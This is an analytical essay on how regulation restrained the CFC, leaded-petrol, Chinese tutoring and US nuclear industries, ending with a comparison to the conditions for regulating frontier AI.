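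Regulation restrained for-profit tutoring in China and the makers of ozone-destroying chemicals and leaded petrol. Nuclear power in the United States is harder to judge, because the government protected and restrained it at the same time.

### Ozone-destroying chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once the usual gases in refrigerators and aerosol sprays. In 1974 two chemists proposed that chlorine from CFCs could destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The American company DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, tried to persuade Congress to wait two or three years for better evidence.

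*There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how companies that used CFCs in their products began to abandon them before the American government acted. Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would give up CFC aerosols, and other consumer brands followed. The American government then restricted aerosols, but European governments did not. As a result, American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market, and production shifted abroad. By the mid-1980s, growing sales for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than replaced the lost aerosol sales. The American rules had hurt American companies without producing a lasting fall in CFC use.

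The Montreal Protocol, signed in September 1987, limited CFCs in every country that joined and barred members from importing them from countries that stayed out. It first required a 50% cut in production by 2000. In 1990 its members agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000, and the United States later brought its own deadline forward to the end of 1995. Industrial countries also set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. Countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to a United Nations assessment from early 2023.

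The decline of CFCs is hard to explain without the treaty. Producers might have left the business anyway, because CFCs had become less profitable and consumers had turned against aerosols. But CFC use was growing again before the treaty, and DuPont had stopped funding research on substitutes because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were available.

DuPont began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986. British scientists had discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica the year before, and DuPont's own scientists had calculated that growing CFC production would cause significant ozone losses. A treaty also suited the company commercially, because it expected strict American rules without one, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too. Few companies could make substitutes, and forecasts put their price at 5 to 10 times that of the common CFCs. MIT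 Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* adds that DuPont's executives realised limits on supply would also raise the price of CFCs.

DuPont later told Congress that it had decided to end production voluntarily, on the basis of the science, more than two years before the treaty required it. The announcement came within a week of a scientific panel's report in March 1988, but Maxwell and Briscoe found that the company had already concluded in 1986 that its future lay in substitutes.

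Most customers could afford the switch from CFCs to substitutes. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a substitute that costs ten times as much adds $18 to the price, less than 4%. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) gives more weight than most accounts to the companies that controlled the technology. Governments found it easier to demand a phase-out once producers had conceded that they could develop substitutes within five years.

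The large chemical companies gained from the treaty, while small producers, especially in developing countries, lost. This resembles the alliance between bootleggers and Baptists, and Maxwell and Briscoe call it a coalition of "the green and the greedy". But DuPont could not control the transition, which it had wanted to last 20 to 30 years. In 1990 Congress taxed the extra profits from CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, which DuPont had hoped would meet up to 40% of future demand. Electronics companies, which had bought the most profitable of the remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or stopped cleaning the boards altogether.

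Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, so enforcement did not depend only on companies' reports. In the 2010s they noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the discovery became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to raise octane, which stops fuel from burning too early in an engine. Lead from exhaust fumes can harm children's mental development and raise adults' blood pressure.

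Federal rules reduced the lead in petrol in two ways. New cars needed catalytic converters from the 1975 model year, and lead ruins them, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made petrol stations sell unleaded fuel. The agency also limited how much lead refineries could use.

| From | Maximum average, grams per gallon | Petrol included in the average |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979 | 0.5, with 0.8 allowed at first | Leaded and unleaded |
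| November 1982 | 1.1 | Leaded only |
| July 1985 | 0.5 | Leaded only |
| January 1986 | 0.1 | Leaded only |
| January 1996 | No lead additives | All petrol for motor vehicles |

The 1982 limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon could be stricter than the first limit of 0.5, because it applied only to leaded petrol, while the first was an average over all petrol. A refinery whose petrol was 60% unleaded could put 1.25 grams into each leaded gallon and still meet the first limit. The 1982 limit would have made it reduce that to 1.1.

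*The Market-based Lead Phasedown* (Newell and Rogers, 2003) attributes about 36% of the fall in lead between 1979 and 1988, or more than half a million tons, to the refinery limits. The main rival explanation is that drivers were replacing old cars with ones that needed unleaded fuel. That reduces the credit due to the refinery limits but not to regulation overall, because federal emissions rules were the reason the new cars needed unleaded fuel.

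From late 1982, refineries could trade rights to use lead. Suppose two refineries each made 100 million gallons of leaded petrol under the limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon. One could cheaply cut its lead to 0.6 grams per gallon, but the other could only get down to 1.6. The first could sell the second the rights to 50 million grams, and their average would still be 1.1. At a cent a gram, roughly the highest price before 1985, those rights would cost $500,000. Refineries could also save rights in 1985 to use under the much stricter limits that followed. By the second quarter of 1987, refineries were trading over half of all lead rights.

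The limits were at first much looser for small refineries, which made up about 60% of all refineries. The smallest could use 2.65 grams of lead a gallon. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration considered relaxing the rules for everyone, and most of the industry supported the idea. But several large companies had already bought equipment to replace lead, and Newell and Rogers write that these companies saw a competitive advantage in keeping the rules and ending the exemptions for small refineries. *Leading the Charge*, another history of the programme, adds that refiners were also responding to strong public opposition to deregulation.

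In January 1983, a federal court struck down a temporary limit on lead in gasoline because the EPA had not given small refiners enough notice, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Small Refiner Lead Phase-Down Task Force v. EPA* (1983). The court upheld the agency's power to set stricter limits, and that July the EPA tightened the rules and ended small refiners' special treatment.

The number of American refineries fell from 324 in 1981 to around 268 within two years. Newell and Rogers attribute most of the fall to the government's 1981 removal of oil price and allocation controls that had favoured small refineries, rather than to the lead rules. Small refineries mostly bought lead credits from their larger rivals, but this still cost them less than meeting the same limit alone.

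Trading made cheating easier. Some 600 businesses that mixed alcohol into petrol entered the credit market, and their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system. Some traders sold credits for fuel they had never made. The EPA responded with audits and in 1987 proposed more than $54 million in penalties, compared with $17.8 million in total through 1986. It could also check each refinery's reported lead use against the additive makers' sales records.

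The US Environmental Protection Agency forecast that the final cuts to lead in petrol would cost refiners $608 million in 1986 and bring benefits worth $7.8 billion. Most of those benefits were expected to come from lower blood pressure, but the rest were still worth three times the cost. Refiners gave up an additive that was worth less than two cents a gallon to them, and they continued to sell petrol.

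### For-profit tutoring in China

In July 2021 the Chinese government banned companies from tutoring children in school subjects for profit during the nine years of compulsory education. Existing companies had to become non-profits, could no longer raise money on the stock market for this work, and could not teach at weekends or in school holidays. Officials wanted to reduce both the pressure on pupils and the cost of raising children.

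As news of the rule leaked, New Oriental's shares fell 54% in one day in New York, Gaotu's fell 63% and TAL's fell 71%. New Oriental's founder wrote the following January that the company had dismissed 60,000 people. According to official figures, tutoring centres for school subjects fell from 124,000 to 4,932 by October 2022, a drop of 96%, and online providers fell from 263 to 34.

The pandemic and a slowing economy also hurt these companies, but neither explains why they stopped teaching school subjects in particular, while lessons in subjects such as art and sport remained legal. The government could enforce the rule quickly because each company needed a licence and the largest were easy to find.

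Tutoring fell by much less than the number of centres. In September 2021 the education ministry warned against disguised tutoring, including by teachers whom families had hired as live-in household staff. Suppose families went from buying 90 million hours of lessons a year from companies and 10 million from private tutors to buying 5 million from companies and 40 million from private tutors. Company teaching would have fallen by 94%, but all tutoring by only 55%. Nobody has a reliable count of the private lessons, so the actual decline is unknown.

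The rule did not change why parents wanted tutoring. A refrigerator works equally well with a different gas, but parents wanted their children to outperform others in competitive exams, and the exams remained. Families who could afford private teachers gained an advantage over those who couldn't, and some private tutors could charge more.

The large companies survived by selling other things. New Oriental expanded its courses for students going abroad and sold groceries through livestreams. Its revenue in the year to May 2024 was about $4.3 billion, roughly the same as in the year before the ban. As with CFCs, the ban ended a line of business but not the company, although New Oriental had never asked for the ban.

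### Nuclear power under the Price–Anderson Act

The US Congress protected nuclear power before there was much of an industry. In the 1950s, electricity companies would not build reactors if one accident could bankrupt them, and private insurers offered only $60 million of cover for each plant. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage.

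The Price–Anderson Act of 1957 added $500 million of government cover and limited total liability to $560 million, or 8% of that worst case. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with payments that every reactor owner would owe after a serious accident at any plant. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978, after a lower court had found that the companies in the case would probably not finish their reactors without it.

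The cap on liability for nuclear accidents is one of the clearest examples of a law that made an industry more secure. Like any liability cap, it did this partly by moving risk onto possible victims, here the people living near reactors.

### Why Americans stopped ordering reactors

Utilities ordered 35 reactors in 1973 but only 3 in 1976, according to Science for the People's *The Dollars and Cents of Nuclear Power*. They ordered the last reactors of that generation in 1978 and later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

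Safety rules for nuclear plants changed quickly in the 1970s. Pielke notes in *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* that the number of federal guides on acceptable design and construction grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Many changes applied to plants already under construction, so builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. In 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator, then stopped issuing operating licences for ten months and introduced new rules on evacuation plans.

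Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. This timing doesn't support the common view that the accident and the rules that followed ended nuclear construction. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman give more weight to other problems. Growth in electricity demand had fallen from about 7% a year to 3%, so demand would take more than 23 years to double instead of about ten. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20% more generating capacity than they need at peak demand, but from 1975 to 1984 they had 30 to 41% more. Interest rates reached about 20% around the time of the accident. Many companies had also started building with as little as 10% of the design complete.

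The Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) collected the reasons utilities gave for cancelling 100 reactors by the end of 1982. The cancelled reactors made up 45% of the capacity utilities had ordered. A utility could give several reasons for one reactor.

| Reason | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecasts of demand | About half |
| Difficulty raising money | 44, including 5 for this reason alone |
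| Changing or uncertain regulation | 37, never for this reason alone |
| Other sources of power had become cheaper | 18 |
| A state refused to approve the plant | 6 |

The companies that gave these reasons had lost about $10 billion on the projects and might have preferred to blame someone else. The reasons also overlap. New safety rules could delay a reactor and raise its cost until coal was cheaper or lenders lost interest, and the utility might then have cited cost or finance. The administration concluded that regulation could create conditions that were sufficient reason to cancel a plant, but was not a sufficient reason by itself.

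Plants that burn coal, oil or gas offer a rough comparison because they faced the same weak demand and high interest rates. Utilities cancelled only 39 of them from 1972 to 1982, and together these had about a fifth of the capacity of the cancelled reactors. Something particular to nuclear power must have made it more vulnerable. Regulation is one possible cause, but reactors also cost more and took longer to build, which made them riskier when demand was falling.

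### How much regulation added to the cost of reactors

Reactors under construction at the time of the 1979 Three Mile Island accident and finished later had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it, and took 2.2 times as long to build. Pielke takes these figures from a 2016 study by Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus. The costs exclude interest, so high borrowing costs can't explain the difference directly. But projects already running late were more likely to be unfinished in 1979, so the reactors finished after the accident probably included more badly run projects, and some of the difference would have existed without any new rules.

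*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) found that 72% of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987 came from indirect costs such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings. Safety rules caused some of these costs by requiring more reviews and inspections, but the figure also includes the cost of poor planning. In one survey from the period, construction workers were unproductive for 75% of their scheduled hours, often because they lacked materials or tools or were in one another's way.

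Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the cost of the containment building, the steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material inside during an accident. Safety staff interfering directly with construction accounted for roughly 30% of the rise in its cost between 1976 and 2017. That figure excludes design changes made for safety, so the full effect of regulation could be larger. However, the building's direct cost was only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost in 1976 and 1987, and other parts may have had different problems.

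Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, compared detailed cost estimates for two versions of the same type of reactor entering service in 1987. A well-run project cost $1.46 billion before interest and took 72 months to build, whereas a typical one cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. Their model attributes 22.2% of the extra cost and 13.0% of the delay to the regulator. It attributes 40.6% of the extra cost to design and management, and 40.1% of the delay to equipment suppliers.

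These percentages depend on assumptions, including that the regulator was responsible for rework caused by incomplete designs. More importantly, both versions were 1987 plants built under similar rules, so the comparison leaves out any cost that regulation added to both. It can show why a typical project did worse than a good one, but not how much cheaper reactors would have been without the new rules.

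The model also uses an interest rate of 4%, far below the rates of the early 1980s. If a utility had already spent $2 billion when a new rule delayed its reactor by 26 months, the delay would add about $180 million in interest at 4%, but about $710 million at 15%. A researcher could reasonably attribute this fourfold difference to either the regulator or the interest rate.

Some writers think regulation explains most of the rise in the cost of nuclear reactors. The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that neither a lack of standard designs nor a lack of public ownership can explain the increase. Pielke points out that France built one series of reactors in 65 to 90 months each, and that South Korea roughly halved its costs over 25 years. Both countries built the same design repeatedly, with one state-owned company in charge. This suggests that stable rules and standard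 designs matter a great deal, but the two usually went together, so their effects are hard to separate.

In *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform*, the economist E. Ray Canterbery treats the higher costs of stricter rules partly as the cost of protecting people who would otherwise bear the risk, as Pigou would have done with factory smoke. On that view, a rule that makes reactors more expensive may be working as intended. That defence is weaker for a rule that makes builders redo finished work if an earlier rule could have prevented the same accident more cheaply.

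Regulation clearly raised the cost of building reactors, and it probably helped end some projects that could have survived weak demand alone. But utilities also had far more capacity than they needed, so regulation alone did not cause most of the collapse. Existing reactors kept running and still produced about 20% of American electricity in 2019.

### Inspection by the nuclear industry

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and enforce its own standards of excellence. The utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December. Its inspectors, many of them on loan from other plants, visit each reactor, grade it and report privately to the utility's chief executive. The institute also shares the grades with the other chief executives, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

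Every company had reason to pay for this, because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all reactors, and the 1975 change to the Price–Anderson Act would have made every owner help pay for the damage. The same reasoning supports the view that regulation can protect an industry from its most careless member.

The nuclear industry's self-inspection worked alongside a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after discovering that operators had been sleeping on duty. The industry's own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, had criticised the plant for years without getting enough change. After the shutdown it pressed the owner's board much harder, and the company's senior executives left. Private inspection seems to have had most influence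 when a public regulator had already acted.

American reactors became much more reliable. Their output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible in 1980 to about 90% by the early 2000s. The institute probably contributed, but so did the NRC's stricter oversight, greater experience, and the sale of many reactors to companies that specialised in running them.

Political support for strict nuclear oversight weakened over time. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* reports that a Republican Congress targeted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the 1990s. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to limit design changes during construction, but Pielke notes that Congress has not made those limits law. *Nuclear power's new rule book* (Joslin, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) calls the current moment the industry's most volatile so far for regulation. Repeated rule changes can discourage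 investment even when each one is meant to help the industry.

### How frontier AI compares

The table lists six conditions that could help a rule restrain an industry.

| Condition | CFCs | Leaded petrol | Chinese tutoring | American nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurable quantity | Yes: tonnes produced | Yes: grams per gallon | Partly: companies, but not private lessons | Partly: reactors, but not their safety | **Disputed** |
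| Available substitute | Yes, at a higher price | Yes, at a small extra cost | No equal substitute | Yes: mainly coal | **Disputed** |
| Few producers | Yes | No: about 250 refineries and 600 blenders | No: 124,000 centres | Yes: four main reactor makers | **Met** |
| Power to stop the activity | Yes | Yes | Yes for companies; weak for private tutors | Yes | **Met in the United States** |
| Cross-border enforcement | Yes: trade limits | Little needed; importers faced the same limits | Little needed | Little needed for domestic plants | **Not met** |
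| Political support that lasted | Yes | Yes, despite an attempt to relax the rules | Leadership support; no electoral test | Weakened from the 1990s | **Disputed** |

Officials can measure the computing power used to train a model, and they could check developers' reports against chip sales, as the EPA checked refiners' reports against sales of the lead additive. But a gram of lead does about the same harm whichever refinery adds it, whereas computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do, especially as algorithms improve. A limit on computing power would therefore be enforceable, but over time it might no longer correspond to how dangerous a model is.

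Whether a substitute exists depends on what customers and developers want. As Rodriguez argued, people could keep using today's models if developers had to wait before building stronger ones. That would satisfy many users, much as the new refrigerants did. But a developer that wants to lead the field, like a parent paying for tutoring, wants an advantage over others, which an older model can't provide. The Chinese case suggests that this demand would survive a ban and move to wherever enforcement was weakest.

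AI looks more like CFCs than petrol because so few firms are at the frontier. That could change if training became much cheaper or developers released the weights of very capable models. The June shutdown of two Anthropic models showed that officials can stop an activity, even though Congress has passed no law setting out when they may do so on safety grounds.

AI differs most from the successful cases in its lack of cross-border enforcement. The Montreal Protocol bound the main producing countries and penalised those outside it. The United States and China have only a hotline for AI incidents, and American chip export controls were not designed to limit both countries equally. When the United States banned CFC aerosols in the 1970s without an international agreement, American companies lost business while total CFC use recovered. An AI law in one country could still reduce harm there, but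 would do much less about a danger that crosses borders.

It is too early to judge political support for AI regulation. Polls have shown support for stricter rules, but Trump has promised to encourage superintelligence, and no federal law on frontier AI has yet been through a change of government or a recession.

The conditions did not matter equally in every case. The EPA removed lead from petrol even though hundreds of businesses were involved and credit trading made them harder to supervise. A low-cost substitute and a quantity that officials could check seem to have mattered more there. In China, the power to close companies was almost complete, but it couldn't make up for the lack of a substitute.

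### What successful cases cannot show

The cases in this section were chosen partly because regulation restrained the industry, so they can't be used to estimate how often it does. This selection can also make a condition look more important than it is. Suppose 50 industries had faced strict limits, and officials could measure the harmful quantity in 40 of them. If the limits worked in 8 of those 40 and in 2 of the other 10, the success rate would be 20% in both groups, so measurement would have made no difference. But someone who studied only the 10 successes would find that officials could measure the harmful quantity in 8 of them, and might conclude that measurement was essential.

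A fair test would start with a list of laws chosen before anyone knew the results. The list would include laws that failed and laws that mainly helped the companies they covered, such as the airline rules that kept out new competitors. It would also include mixed cases such as meat inspection and drug approval, which burdened companies but seem to have helped some of the largest.

Requiring a decline also excludes laws that stop a dangerous product from ever appearing. The superintelligence ban proposed by Sanders and Casar would be such a law. If it worked, there would be no fall in output to measure, and researchers would have to estimate what developers would have built without it.
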